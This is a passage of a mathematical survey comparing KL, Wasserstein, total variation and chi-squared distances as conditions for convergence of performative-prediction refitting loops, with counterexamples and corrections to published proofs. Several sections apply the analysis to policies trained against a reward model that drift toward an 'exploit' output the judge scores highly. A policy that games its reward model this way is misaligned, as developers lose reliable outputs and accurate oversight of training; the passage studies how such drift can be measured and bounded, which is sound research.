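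Xue and Sun's credit experiment has the same difficulty in a more extreme form. The developer believes that applicants shift their features with strength 0.5, but the true strength may be anywhere from 0 to 1. The guarantee requires the true distribution to lie inside the ball. If the true strength isn't 0.5, the 14,878 separate records fall at different points, so the KL divergence is infinite and no KL ball contains the true distribution. To choose ρ, Xue and Sun estimate the divergence as if the features were Gaussian, a method they call inexact.

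Even so, with a small or moderate ρ, their robust model had a lower worst-case loss than the ordinary one when the true strength could vary widely. This is probably because giving weight to high-loss records penalizes large parameters. In the Gaussian example, the extra term is exactly such a penalty. KL balls also suit errors that involve no new data. For example, if a minority makes up 20% of a population, the KL divergence of its distribution from that of the whole population is at most ln 5, about 1.61, because every member of the minority is already in the population.

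*Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation* (Wang, Wang and Johansson, 2026) replaces KL with a Wasserstein ball, partly because it allows shifts in support. The ball uses the squared 2-Wasserstein distance, which is the average squared distance that probability must travel, while the paper's sensitivity condition uses W1.

| | Xue and Sun | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
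| Ball | KL divergence | Squared 2-Wasserstein distance |
| Order | Candidate first, expected distribution second | Makes no difference |
| Centre of the ball | The developer's estimate of D(θ) | A sample of the data that θ causes |
| Aim | Lowest worst-case loss on the model's own data | A stable point |
| New data points | None | Any in the permitted domain |

Wang and colleagues mistakenly list Xue and Sun's method, which is for finding the best model, among methods for finding stable points.

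In practice, Wang and colleagues set a price λ on distance instead of a fixed radius. For each record ξ, their algorithm searches for the point ζ that maximizes

loss at ζ − λ‖ξ − ζ‖²,

and then refits the model on these displaced points, which need not have occurred before. The squared distance makes remote outputs expensive. If 1% of the probability goes to an exploit 100 units away, the cost is 100, as much as moving every record by 10 units. In W1 the same exploit costs 1, as much as moving every record by a single unit. A ball that uses squared distance must therefore be very large before it contains a remote exploit with a noticeable share.

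This protection slows convergence, because the displaced points themselves change with the model. When λ is constant, Wang and colleagues' contraction factor comes to

(β/γ) · (2λε + β)/μ,

where μ is now the curvature of the search for ζ, equal to 2λ minus the largest curvature of the loss in the data. If λ is very large, records hardly move and the factor returns to εβ/γ. With β = γ = 1, ε = 0.5, λ = 6 and μ = 10, it is 0.7 instead of 0.5.

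Wang and colleagues compared their method with Xue and Sun's and with ordinary refitting on the credit data, for values of ε up to 80. Ordinary refitting was the most accurate after deployment when ε was 0, but both robust methods were more accurate at every higher value. This is good evidence for robust methods in general, but not for Wasserstein balls in particular, since the KL method also helped with shifts that its ball does not formally contain. The test also did not include an exploit. The argument that a KL ball leaves out new outputs is mathematically sound, but this experiment does not show how much leaving them out matters.

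### A loop that never settles, however small ε is

The convergence theorem of Mofakhami and colleagues uses chi-squared. They showed that W1 cannot replace it there by giving a counterexample in which refitting never converges, however small ε is.

The inputs x lie between 0 and 3ε. Write u for tanh θ + 2, which is always between 1 and 3. The model predicts

f(x) = u·x/ε,

and the part of the loss that depends on the prediction is

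(γ/2)f² − (15γ/4)f.

This is lowest at f = 15/4 for every x. After deployment, all the data are at the point x = εu.

For two models with values u and u′, the data distributions are ε|u − u′| apart in W1. Mofakhami and colleagues measure the distance between models as the root mean square difference between their predictions over the whole interval, which is √3·|u − u′| here. The sensitivity is therefore at most ε. The gradient of the loss with respect to the prediction is γ(f − 15/4), and since f lies between 0 and 9, its magnitude is at most M = 21γ/4.

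Now refit. At the point x = εu, a new model with value u(next) predicts u(next)·u, and the loss is lowest when this equals 15/4. In terms of θ,

(tanh θ(next) + 2)(tanh θ + 2) = 15/4.

If tanh θ is −1/2, then u is 1.5 and the refit has u = 2.5, so tanh θ becomes 1/2. The next refit brings it back to −1/2, and the loop alternates between these two models forever. The same happens from other starting points, because any u between 1.25 and 3 becomes 3.75/u and then u again. The loop has a stable point at u = √3.75, about 1.94, but never reaches it from elsewhere in this range.

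None of this depends on ε. With ε = 0.01, the data alternate between 0.015 and 0.025, so W1 is only 0.01 in each round. Replacing chi-squared with W1 in Mofakhami and colleagues' theorem, and changing nothing else, gives a contraction factor of about 0.09, which would mean very fast convergence. Total variation, by contrast, is at its maximum of 1 in every round, and chi-squared is infinite. Someone who monitored only W1 would see a tiny shift in each round, even though the loop never settles.

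### Why ε means nothing without β

The counterexample from Mofakhami and colleagues proves that W1 cannot replace chi-squared in their theorem if the other conditions stay the same. But those conditions limit the size of the gradient, whereas the W1 theorem requires a limit on how fast the gradient changes with the data. The following analysis, which is not from their paper, shows that the example breaks this second limit for every ε.

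Take u as the model's parameter. The loop produces data only between ε and 3ε, and there the curvature of the loss in u is γx²/ε², which is at least γ. The loss is therefore γ-strongly convex, as the W1 theorem requires. Its gradient with respect to u is

γ·(x/ε)·(ux/ε − 15/4),

and the slope of this gradient in x is

(γ/ε)·(2ux/ε − 15/4).

The slope approaches its largest value, 14.25γ/ε, as u approaches 3 and x approaches 3ε. So β is 14.25γ/ε. The sensitivity with respect to u is ε, which gives

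εβ/γ = 14.25

however small ε is. Perdomo and colleagues require a value below 1, so their theorem never promised that this loop would converge. At the stable point itself, the slope is 3.75γ/ε and the curvature is 3.75γ, so the local value of εβ/γ is exactly 1. This is the borderline between approaching a stable point and moving away from it, which fits a loop that does neither.

The example is easier to understand in different units. Dividing every x by ε leaves the predictions, losses and refits unchanged, but the data now lie between 0 and 3, the sensitivity is 1 and β is 14.25γ, so nothing in the example is small any more.

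The same holds for any change of unit, like the earlier one from words to characters. Multiplying all data by a constant c multiplies ε by c and divides β by c. Total variation, chi-squared and KL are the same in any unit, which makes reported values easier to compare. A developer can't judge convergence from a W1 of 0.01 between two rounds of a policy's outputs without knowing β in the same unit.

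Perdomo and colleagues' β also limits how fast the gradient changes with the model, and changing the unit of the data does not affect this limit. Their proof of convergence for exact refits does not use the limit, and Khorsandi and colleagues leave it out of their β. With Khorsandi and colleagues' version, the condition does not depend on the unit at all.

A small W1 can therefore accompany a large change in the average gradient only where β is large. The defence of W1 is sound, but the difficulty is then to find a β that holds over every region the policy can reach.

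Perdomo and colleagues ran into this problem in their simulation, where applicants' features shift with the model and the smoothness of the loss depends on how large the features are. Bounding the smoothness over all possible models would have taken more work, so they calculated the worst case only over the models the loop visited. That is enough to interpret a finished simulation, but a developer who wants a guarantee before deployment does not yet know which models the loop will visit.

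They also assume that the gradient changes by at most 2 per unit of change in the data, which is too low. For the logistic loss, changing only a record's outcome from 0 to 1 changes the gradient by the length of the record's feature vector. With ten features of unit variance, the average squared length is 10, so some records must have a length of at least √10, or about 3.2. This doesn't affect the simulation, because applicants who adjust their features keep the same outcome. But in a loop with a reward model, people may well judge new outputs differently from similar old ones.

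Even between records with the same outcome, the gradient of the logistic loss can change by as much as

1 + ‖x‖·‖θ‖/4

per unit of distance. If ‖θ‖ is 4, this limit is 2 for records of length 1 but 101 for records of length 100. A policy that pushes some feature to extreme values can therefore raise β as it goes, even if each step is short in W1. A known cap on the features and the parameters would give a value of β that also holds for outputs nobody has seen.

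## The case for total variation

Total variation (TV) avoids the difficulty of finding β for unseen outputs. It needs only a limit on the gradient's size, which a developer can often build into the loss. TV also directly bounds how much more often exploits can occur after a refit.

### A bound on every event

If the total variation distance between the old and new output distributions is 0.01, no event has become more than one percentage point more likely. This holds for "the output is an exploit", for "the judge prefers the output" and for events nobody has thought to check, so the bound doesn't require a list of exploits.

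Devroye, Mehrabian and Reddad (2018) recall in *The total variation distance between high-dimensional Gaussians* that TV is at most t exactly when draws from the two distributions can be paired so that they differ with probability at most t. With a TV of 0.01, 99% of the pairs can be identical. Applying the same function to both sets of outputs never increases TV, and an invertible function leaves it unchanged. Switching to another embedding therefore doesn't change TV as long as different texts still map to different points, whereas the choice of ground distance changed W1 a thousandfold for the exploit above.

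TV also suits a system that behaves predictably in most cases and arbitrarily in the rest. Lin and Zrnic (2023), in *Plug-in Performative Optimization*, study a developer who models how people respond to predictions and picks the best predictor according to that model. Suppose a share p of the population doesn't respond as the model assumes. However these people respond, the true distribution is within p of the modelled one in TV. If the loss is at most B in absolute value, then with unlimited data the developer's choice is at most 4Bp worse than the best predictor. A W1 bound would also require a limit on how far these people can move. Lin and Zrnic prove results for both distances and note that which one is tighter depends on the problem.

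For language models TV is also easy to estimate, because the model gives a computable probability to every text. The outputs that lose probability lose as much in total as the others gain, so

TV(P, Q) = average of max(0, 1 − P(z)/Q(z)) over z drawn from Q.

The averaged quantity lies between 0 and 1, so averaging it over 10,000 old outputs gives a standard error of at most 0.005. If an exploit comes to make up 1% of the answers and every old output loses 1% of its probability, the estimate is 0.01, even if the exploit is not in the sample. The developer can then tell that probability has moved, but not which outputs gained it.

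### Refitting without convexity

Li and Wai proved a result for each of the two distances without the convexity that Perdomo and colleagues' theorem requires. In each round, their loop draws one data point or a small batch from the data that the current model causes, takes a small gradient step to reduce the loss, and deploys the result without fitting the model exactly. Because a non-convex loss may have several best fits, they look for a model whose average loss gradient, on the data it causes, is close to zero.

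After T steps of size 1/√T, the expected squared length of this gradient at a randomly chosen step is at most

A/√T + 4Cε(σ + Cε).

Here σ² is an upper bound on the variance of the gradient noise, and A depends on the starting loss, the noise and the smoothness of the loss in θ. If the noise grows with the gradient, the formula has one more constant. The first term goes to zero as the number of steps grows, leaving the second term as a bias.

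| | W1 version | TV version |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | W1 ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖ | TV ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖ |
| Condition on the loss | changes by at most L₀ per unit of ground distance | size at most ℓmax |
| Constant C | L₀ | 2ℓmax |
| Rate | 1/√T | 1/√T |
| Bias when every step is deployed | 4Cε(σ + Cε) | 4Cε(σ + Cε) |
| Bias with very many steps per deployment | 16C²ε² | 16C²ε² |

The last row also requires a bounded gradient. With C = σ = 1 and ε = 0.01, the bias is about 0.04 when every step is deployed, which corresponds to a gradient of length 0.2. With very many steps per deployment, the bias is 0.0016, which corresponds to a gradient of length 0.04.

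The two versions differ only in C, so choosing between them depends on which constant a developer can establish. Li and Wai point out that L₀ can be hard to verify. For example, their sigmoid loss lies between 0 and 1 for any data and any model, so ℓmax = 1, but its L₀ is proportional to ‖θ‖ and is unbounded unless θ is bounded. For a loss between 0 and 1, we can take C = 1 instead of 2, because subtracting 1/2 from the loss halves the bound on its absolute value without changing any difference of averages.

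Neither version requires ε to be below a threshold, but this advantage is limited. With C = σ = ε = 1, the bias is 8, so any loss whose gradient never exceeds 2.8 satisfies the bound automatically. A small gradient also does not mean that a loop has settled. In the earlier example with loss βyθ and outcome y = εθ, exact refits alternate between 1 and −1 forever, although the gradient at both models has size only βε.

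Li and Wai's experiments test only the W1 version. In the synthetic experiment, all 800 records shift by −εθ, so TV is 1 after almost any change of model, as with Perdomo and colleagues' loan applicants. The average gradient levelled off at a higher value for larger ε, as the theorem predicts. In another experiment, a neural network classified 4,601 emails as spam or not under a similar kind of shift, but the strength of the shift made little difference. Li and Wai suspect this is because of how they modelled the shift.

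### Prediction sets and the threshold at L = 1

Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, chose total variation (TV) because they needed to control the probability that a prediction set contains the true outcome. Conformal prediction gives a set of possible outcomes instead of a single prediction, and uses held-out data to make the set large enough to contain the true outcome with a chosen probability, say 90%. In a refitting loop, this guarantee should hold on the data that the stable model causes. Suppose a model is within distance d of the stable one, and let L be the sensitivity in TV. If a developer calibrates the sets on the data that this model causes, they contain the true outcome on the stable model's data with probability at least 90% minus Ld. With L = 0.5 and d = 0.04, that is 88%.

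Their lending example shows where L comes from. A bank lends to everyone whose score is at least θ, and getting a loan changes an applicant's chance of repayment by λ. Moving the cutoff affects only applicants whose scores lie between the old and the new one. If the density of scores never exceeds B, the share of applicants affected is at most B times the move. TV is then at most λB times the move, so L = λB. With λ = 0.2 and B = 2, moving the cutoff by 0.05 affects at most 10% of applicants, and TV is at most 0.02. The map jumps only if many applicants share the same score, because then no finite B exists.

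Mahrous and Di Pietro prove that if L is 1 or more, no procedure with finite data can guarantee both the chosen coverage and informative sets (sets that leave out at least one outcome) for every map with that sensitivity. Their proof uses two coins whose chance of heads depends on the prediction θ. The first coin's chance is θ + e, capped at 1 − e, and the second's is θ − e, but never below e. The stable points are 1 − e and e, so the right set is {heads} for the first coin and {tails} for the second. But under any model, the coins' chances of heads differ by at most 2e, so n tosses cannot reliably tell them apart if e is small compared with 1/n.

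Below the threshold, refitting needs more data as L grows. If the chance of heads is a + Lθ, the stable point is a/(1 − L), so an error of δ in a shifts the stable point by δ/(1 − L). Sampling error shrinks as 1/√n, so the same accuracy takes 1/(1 − L)² times as much data, which is 4 times as much at L = 0.5 and 100 times as much at L = 0.9.

None of this favours TV over W1. The proofs use only yes-or-no outcomes, and TV equals W1 when the two outcomes are 1 apart. For squared error, β equals γ, so L = 1 is the old threshold εβ/γ = 1.

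Most of their simulations use a Gaussian outcome with mean 0.3 + Lθ and standard deviation 1. To bring coverage within two percentage points of the target, the loop needed a sample of about

107/(1 − L)² + 97

for L up to 0.7. By this fit, L = 0.7 takes 6.3 times as much data as L = 0, rather than 11 times, because part of the cost is fixed. The loss of coverage depended almost entirely on the product Ld while that product was at most 0.3. With coins and 300,000 tosses, the procedure returned the full set of outcomes more and more often as L approached 1. At exactly L = 1, it failed in every run with 5,000 tosses or more. On credit data in which applicants react to the model, sets calibrated on old records fell well below 90% coverage, while refitting and recalibrating kept coverage close to 90% at the price of wider intervals.

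In the Gaussian simulations, L is the speed at which the mean moves, which is the sensitivity in W1. The sensitivity in total variation is only about 0.4L. The growth in the amount of data needed, which these simulations confirm, therefore follows the W1 constant.

### Why small moves do not imply a small TV

Mahrous and Di Pietro also mix up the two sensitivities when they discuss people who adjust their records. They argue that if each person's best response changes by at most L per unit of change in the model, the map has sensitivity L in TV, but their argument establishes only a W1 bound. In their example, a person moves from x to x + θ/(2c), where c sets the penalty for moving, so L is 1/(2c).

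TV also depends on how closely the records lie together, as with the shifted Gaussians above. If a Gaussian with standard deviation σ shifts by δ, TV is the probability that a standard normal variable lies within δ/(2σ) of zero, a formula that Devroye and colleagues quote. This is about 0.4δ/σ when δ is small relative to σ.

| Shift as a multiple of σ | TV | Approximation 0.4δ/σ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
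| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 1.6 |

The TV between a point mass and a shifted copy of it is 1, however short the move. When everyone moves by the same δ and the density has a single peak of height B, TV is at most Bδ. The correct value of L in this example is therefore at most B/(2c), which requires the same kind of limit on the density as in the lending example. With c = 10, the best-response rule gives L = 0.05, well below the threshold, but if σ is 0.01, the sensitivity in TV is 0.4 × 0.05/0.01 = 2.

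The confusion can also make a diverging loop look safe. For models with continuous parameters, Mahrous and Di Pietro use the contraction factor Lβ/γ from Perdomo and colleagues, but insert the TV sensitivity where the original theorem uses the W1 sensitivity. Suppose the outcome is Gaussian with mean 0.3 + 2θ and standard deviation 10, and the loss is ½(y − θ)². Each refit moves θ to 0.3 + 2θ, which doubles its distance from the stable point. Yet the TV sensitivity is 0.08 and β = γ = 1, so the factor is 0.08, which suggests very fast convergence. The TV version of the theorem does not apply because the gradient of this loss is unbounded.

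A bounded loss is not enough either. For a finite set of models with a loss between 0 and 1, Mahrous and Di Pietro claim that L < 1 suffices if the best fit always beats the other models by some margin. The following game, which is not from their paper, is a counterexample. A model guesses heads, guesses tails or abstains. The loss is 1 for a wrong guess, 0 for a right one and 0.45 for abstaining. Heads has probability 0.4 if the deployed model guesses heads, 0.6 if it guesses tails, and 0.5 if it abstains. If we set the distance between any two models to 1, the sensitivity in TV is 0.2. Abstaining is stable, but a loop that starts with heads alternates between heads and tails forever. Their proof works once the loop is near the stable point, but it assumes without justification that the loop gets there. The condition 2εM < γ avoids this problem because it compares the shift in the data with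 the curvature of the loss.

Sensitivity can be infinite even when the starting density is smooth, because people may all move to the same point. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2021) shows that fully informed people who face an accept-or-reject rule either move exactly to its boundary or stay where they are. This is why TV stayed above 0.2 in the earlier loan example no matter how little the cutoff moved.

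Real populations often look smoother. Jagadeesan and colleagues cite credit scores from 2003 that show no jump at 620, a common cutoff for prime-rate loans, and Yelp restaurant ratings that show no significant jump where the site rounds to the next half star. Scores in New York's high school exit exams did jump at the cutoffs, because teachers nudged them up, but the jumps disappeared after a grading reform. Jagadeesan and colleagues therefore propose a model in which each person responds to a slightly distorted version of the rule, so that the overall response changes smoothly. So a finite TV sensitivity is more plausible for people than the theory of perfect responses suggests.

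### A policy with a KL penalty

For an optimized policy, the usual penalty for leaving the base policy provides the smoothness. Suppose training maximizes the average score minus λ times the KL divergence from the base policy. The best policy then gives each output its base probability times exp(score/λ), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Let a refit change the scores, and let R be the gap between the largest and the smallest change. Then

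TV ≤ R/(4λ).

As the scores change, each output gains or loses probability in proportion to how far its score change is from the average change, and the mean size of that deviation is at most R/2.

In the earlier example, the honest answer scores 0.70 and a refit raises the exploit's score from 0.69 to 0.71. If the two have equal base probabilities and λ = 0.1, the exploit's share rises from 47.5% to 52.5%, and the TV bound is 0.05. With λ = 0.001, the exploit's share rises from almost 0% to almost 100%, and the bound is 5, which is useless because TV cannot exceed 1. An advantage of TV is that the bound holds however improbable the exploit was under the base policy and however far it lies from other outputs.

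We can now apply the TV theorem to a simple loop with a reward model, although the result is sobering. Let scores be weighted sums of features, with feature lists of length at most 1. Each round trains a policy from the same base policy, draws pairs of outputs, and fits the usual comparison loss plus (γ/2)‖θ‖². For two reward models a distance s apart, R is at most 2s, so TV is at most s/(2λ) for single outputs and s/λ for pairs. With ε = 1/λ and M = 2, the condition 2εM < γ becomes

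γλ > 4.

But such a strong penalty on θ keeps the length of θ at or below 2/γ, so the scores of any two outputs differ by at most 4/γ, which is less than λ. The policy therefore makes each output at most e ≈ 2.7 times as likely as the base policy does. If an exploit has a base probability of 10⁻¹², its probability under the policy stays below 3 × 10⁻¹².

In this setting, the theorem therefore guarantees convergence only if the policy barely optimizes and barely reaches any new region. Loops with stronger optimization may also converge, but this argument does not prove it.

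### Rewordings and rare disasters

TV ignores what the outputs are like, so it can be too large or too small for a developer's purposes. If a refit makes the policy begin every answer with "Certainly" instead of "Sure", every text changes and TV is 1. With M = 1, the theorem allows the average gradient to change by up to 2. If the gradient differs by at most 0.001 between the two wordings, the true change is at most 0.001. If a policy's style drifts from round to round, TV can be near 1 every time, and the developer learns nothing about exploits from it.

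One remedy is to compute TV on a summary of each output, such as its topic and a judge's verdict. This distance is never larger than TV on the full texts, and rewordings may no longer add to it. The convergence bound still holds if the gradient depends only on the summary. Otherwise, the distance can miss an exploit that leaves the summary unchanged.

The opposite complaint is that TV is about 0.01 for any new exploit that takes up 1% of the outputs, whether it adds a superfluous sentence or leaks a customer's records. There is a good reply to this. The average loss rises most if that 1% of the probability moves from outputs with the lowest loss to outputs with the highest, so

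change in average loss ≤ TV × (highest loss − lowest loss).

The exploit can raise the average loss by at most 0.01 if the loss ranges from 0 to 1, but by as much as 10,000 if it ranges from 0 to a million. The dispute is therefore about whether the loss has a known upper limit, and rewards or costs without one need a separate argument.

A developer can limit the fitting loss by capping the reward model's scores. If scores must lie between −5 and 5, the usual loss on a single comparison varies by at most 10. The cap keeps rare outputs from disrupting the refit, but it does not limit the harm they do in the world. It also weakens the refit's correction of exploits. If comparisons that involve the exploit make up 1% of the data, fixing all of them lowers the average loss by at most 0.1, even if each exploit does a thousand times as much harm as an ordinary mistake.

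## The case for chi-squared divergence

Total variation is 0.01 both when a common answer goes from 50% to 51% of a policy's outputs and when an exploit goes from one output in a trillion to one in a hundred. Chi-squared divergence is 0.0004 in the first case and 10⁸ in the second. This sharp difference is a reason to use chi-squared when the main worry is new regions. Chi-squared also supports a convergence theorem for neural networks.

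### How far old judgements reach

Suppose a developer has n judged outputs from the old policy Q and wants to estimate the average loss of the new policy P before collecting more. The standard method weights each old output by its density ratio P(z)/Q(z). The average squared weight under Q is exactly 1 + χ²(P‖Q), so if the loss lies between 0 and 1, the variance of the estimate is at most

(1 + χ²(P‖Q))/n.

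With a divergence of 1, the developer may need twice as many judgements as before to reach the same accuracy. With a divergence of 10⁸, even 10,000 judgements may be almost useless. If P can produce outputs that Q cannot, the weighted average leaves them out, however large n is.

The developer should estimate chi-squared by sampling from the new policy, P. A sample of 10,000 old outputs would almost certainly miss the exploit, and the average squared relative change would give an estimate of about 0.0001. New outputs can be used instead because 1 + χ² equals the average density ratio under P. About 100 of 10,000 new outputs would be the exploit, each with a ratio of 10¹⁰, which gives the correct value of about 10⁸.

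### A theorem for neural networks

People react to a model's predictions, whatever parameters produce them. Mofakhami and colleagues therefore write the data distribution as D(f), where f is the model's prediction function, and measure the distance between two models by their predictions:

‖f − f′‖² = average of (f(x) − f′(x))² over x from the base distribution,

which is the population before any deployment. This suits reward models, since a policy in training receives only their scores.

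It also removes the main obstacle to a theorem about networks. The squared error ½(f(x) − y)² is generally not convex in a deep network's weights, but its curvature in the prediction f(x) is always 1. The theorem has four conditions:

- χ²(D(f′)‖D(f)) ≤ ε‖f − f′‖² for all available models f and f′.
- The base density of any input x is at most C times its density under any D(f). (A weaker condition on averages is enough.)
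- The loss is γ-strongly convex in the prediction.
- The gradient of the loss with respect to the prediction never exceeds M.

If the set of available prediction functions is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of two of its members, each refit multiplies the distance between any two models by at most

√(Cε)·M/γ.

The loop converges if this factor is below 1. The proof first compares two refits on the current data D(f), then uses C to convert the result into a distance on the base distribution.

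Total variation can't simply replace chi-squared in this proof. The proof has to bound the average product of three factors: the gradient, the difference between the two refits' predictions, and the relative change in probability. The proof controls only the mean square of the difference in predictions, so two networks could agree almost everywhere and still disagree strongly on rare inputs. If new data concentrate on those inputs, the average product can be large even though little probability has moved, a case that chi-squared covers but total variation doesn't.

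Of the two conditions on the data, C stops old inputs from disappearing, because each must keep at least 1/C of its original density, and the sensitivity condition stops new inputs from appearing. Since the sensitivity condition covers both orders of every pair of models, all models must lead to data with the same support. Hardt notes that repeated training on generated text can lose support, which would also violate the theorem's conditions.

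The theorem measures distance between models with an average over the base distribution, which causes trouble for reward models. Suppose two reward models differ by 1 in the score of an exploit with base probability 10⁻¹² and agree on everything else. Their distance is only 10⁻⁶. If the first leaves the policy at its base distribution and the second makes it give the exploit in 1% of its answers, chi-squared is about 10⁸, so ε must be at least about 10²⁰. The average is reasonable for loan applicants, because most of them react to their own predictions, but a policy in training responds to the highest scores it can find, even on very rare outputs.

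Networks of a fixed size do not form a convex set either, since the average of two such networks is generally not a network of the same size. Mofakhami and colleagues first stated the theorem without the convexity requirement and later corrected it. For networks with squared error, the corrected version doubles the factor to 2√(Cε)·M/γ, because without convexity the proof can use only half the curvature. It also guarantees only that the loop gets close to the stable point, within a distance that depends on κ, the largest error with which the networks can approximate the ideal predictor for each distribution.

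### Redrawing what the model rejects

To show that a plausible kind of feedback can meet these conditions, Mofakhami and colleagues propose a model called resample-if-rejected. A social media platform, for example, rejects a post x with probability g(x), and the user replaces it with another. In the model the replacement is a fresh draw from the original population, and the platform accepts it without a second check. If p is the original density, the new one is

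p(x) · (1 − g(x) + average of g).

The part 1 − g(x) comes from posts accepted at the first attempt, and the average of g comes from the replacements.

They set the rejection probability to g(x) = f(x) + δ and let predictions f(x) lie between 0 and 1 − δ, so the platform rejects even the least suspicious post with probability δ. Suppose δ is 0.7, 80% of posts get a prediction of 0, and 20% get a prediction of 0.3. The rejection probabilities are then 0.7 and 1, and their average across posts is 0.76. The density of ordinary posts is multiplied by 1.06 and that of suspicious posts by 0.76, so the suspicious share falls from 20% to 15.2%.

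This multiplier is never below δ, so C = 1/δ. Switching from one model to another changes the multiplier at x by the difference in their predictions at x minus the average difference. If we square this change, divide it by the multiplier, which is at least δ, and average over x, we get at most ‖f − f′‖²/δ, so ε is also 1/δ. With squared error and outcomes coded as 0 and 1 − δ, γ is 1 and M is 1 − δ, so the factor for a convex set of models is (1 − δ)/δ.

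| δ | Factor, convex set | Factor, networks | Guaranteed final distance, networks | Range of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 18 | none | 0.9 |
| 0.4 | 1.5 | 3 | none | 0.6 |
| 0.7 | 0.43 | 0.86 | about 45κ | 0.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.22 | about 5κ | 0.1 |

Convergence is guaranteed when δ is above 0.5 with a convex set, and above about 0.67 with networks. The fourth column follows from the constants in the corrected theorem. At δ = 0.7 the guarantee is informative only if κ is below about 0.007, because otherwise 45κ exceeds the whole range of predictions.

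Mofakhami and colleagues ran the loop on credit data for these four values of δ, using a two-layer network with six hidden units and redrawing only the features that applicants can easily change. They report that the results matched the theory. The loop converged at 0.7 and 0.9, and it also did so with 8, 16 and 32 hidden units. The theory makes no prediction at 0.1 and 0.4, so the runs at those values could not have contradicted it. Mofakhami and colleagues suggest that the network learns to rely less on the changeable features because they are redrawn at random while the outcome stays the same.

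The guarantee covers only weak feedback. For networks, the model must reject at least two thirds of first attempts regardless of what it predicts. At δ = 0.9 it rejects at least nine in ten, so most of the reaction does not depend on the model.

A more serious limitation is that every replacement comes from the original population. No density can rise above 2 − δ times its original value, so an exploit with a base probability of 10⁻¹² never reaches 2 × 10⁻¹². Redrawing only some of the features can produce combinations missing from the dataset, but the theory assumes these features are independent of the rest, so every such combination has positive probability from the start. The example that verifies the chi-squared assumption can therefore never produce a new output, but a real user who rewrites a rejected post may well write something nobody has posted before.

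### Removing the density ratio

Khorsandi and colleagues removed C from the convergence factor. Their sensitivity condition measures the distance between f and f′ on the current data D(f), so the proof no longer has to convert that distance. The factor becomes √ε·M/γ, but the set of models must now be compact as well as convex. If the old condition holds with constant ε, the new one holds with a constant of at most Cε, so the new guarantee is never worse.

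They also claim an improvement for the resampling model, where their formula lowers the relevant constant from 1/δ² ≈ 3.31 to 2.37 at δ = 0.55. But the last step of the proof treats a distance as if it were its own square, which fails for small distances. Suppose one model always rejects a region with 0.1% of the population and rejects everything else with probability 0.55, and a second model differs only in making slightly lower predictions in that region. The chi-squared divergence is then 3.30 times the squared distance, and the ratio approaches 1/δ² as the region shrinks. The new theorem therefore gives no improvement in this example, and the guarantee still starts at δ = 0.5.

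Khorsandi and colleagues add a lower bound, according to which some loops converge no faster than the factor √ε·M/γ allows. Their proof uses Gaussian data whose mean moves with the prediction. For two Gaussians with the same covariance matrix Σ and means that differ by Δ, it takes chi-squared to be

1 − exp(−½ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ).

This can't be right, because it never exceeds 1, while chi-squared has no upper limit. The formula comes from Nielsen and Okamura (2022), in *On the f-divergences between densities of a multivariate location or scale family*, where it appears to be a slip. Their own formula for a whole family of such divergences gives

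exp(ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ) − 1

for chi-squared. *Floodgate* (2020), a paper on variable importance, and *ProxPI* (2026), a paper on control by sampling, derive formulas for general covariances that reduce to the same value when the covariances are equal.

For small shifts, the correct value is twice the one in the proof, so the example is about 2ε-sensitive. It shows only that the factor must be at least about 0.76 times √ε·M/γ.

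A coin like the one in Perdomo and colleagues' paper repairs the argument. Let the outcome y be 1 or −1 with average sθ, where θ is the prediction, and let the loss be ½(θ − y)². Each refit multiplies θ by s. The chi-squared divergence of the coin for θ′ from the coin for θ, with the latter as reference, is s²(θ − θ′)²/(1 − s²θ²). With s = 0.8 and predictions between −0.01 and 0.01, the theorem's factor is 0.808 and the true one is 0.8, and narrowing that range brings the two closer. So the claim is correct despite the error in its published proof. The same formula appears in their lower bound for loops that mix data from several rounds, where the correction reduces the constant multiplying √ε·M/γ from about 0.42 to about 0.30.

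### Training on the last two rounds

Khorsandi and colleagues also studied loops that fit each model to an equal mixture of the data from the last two rounds. Successive training sets then share half their data, which should make the loop steadier. They state that, if C is close to 1, the loop converges as long as √ε·M/γ is below 2/√3 ≈ 1.155, instead of 1. The condition still requires a finite chi-squared divergence between the data of any two single models, which excludes new outputs.

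The proof of this threshold contains an arithmetic error. Two models two rounds apart differ by at most twice the largest recent step, so their squared distance is at most four times the square of that step. The proof uses two instead of four. With the correct factor, the improvement disappears and the threshold is 1 again.

The theorem itself is false, as shown by this counterexample, which is not from the literature. There are two groups of equal size with outcomes 1 or −1, and a model predicts their averages as a and b, so each model is a point (a, b) in the plane. When a model is deployed, the true averages become its point rotated by 18° around the origin and moved 10% further out. The available models are all the points within 0.01 of the origin, and the loss is again ½(prediction − y)². Every condition holds, with C = 1 and √ε·M/γ ≈ 1.11.

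If the loop starts at the edge of the allowed disc, then after a few rounds each refit lies 12° ahead of the last one. The midpoint of the last two models is 6° behind the newest, and the feedback then turns it 18° forward. Averaging moves the point inwards by about 0.5%, but the 10% stretch more than offsets this, so the loop stays at the edge. It circles the disc forever, once every 30 rounds, and never reaches the stable point at the centre.

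Fitting to the last two rounds helps when a loop overshoots. If s = −1.1 in the coin example, ordinary refits swing between positive and negative predictions, and the swings grow until they reach the limit. With this method, the swings shrink by about a quarter per round, and the loop converges for any s between −2 and 0.

This probably explains Khorsandi and colleagues' experimental results. On the credit data with δ = 0.55, averaged over 500 runs, using two rounds of data instead of one nearly halved the change in a model's loss caused by its own deployment. Longer windows helped further, with diminishing returns, and reduced the oscillations in the loss. A simulated price competition between two ride-share firms gave similar results. The experiments are good evidence that older data dampen oscillation, but they provide no evidence about exploits, because the credit simulation again only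 redraws existing feature values.

### What an infinite value means

Supporters of chi-squared can argue that the bound should give no guarantee when the divergence is infinite. Data from the old policy don't limit what a refitted network predicts for outputs outside their support, so two networks that agree on all the old data may disagree completely on a new exploit. If the policy moves to that exploit, no bound based on old data should guarantee that the next refits will be close together.

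Critics can reply that chi-squared divergence treats all new outputs alike. It is infinite for a harmful exploit, for a harmless rewording, and for Perdomo and colleagues' loan applicants, whose loop can still converge. An infinite value doesn't show that a loop diverges, only that the theorem doesn't apply, and this is the case where a developer would most want a theorem.

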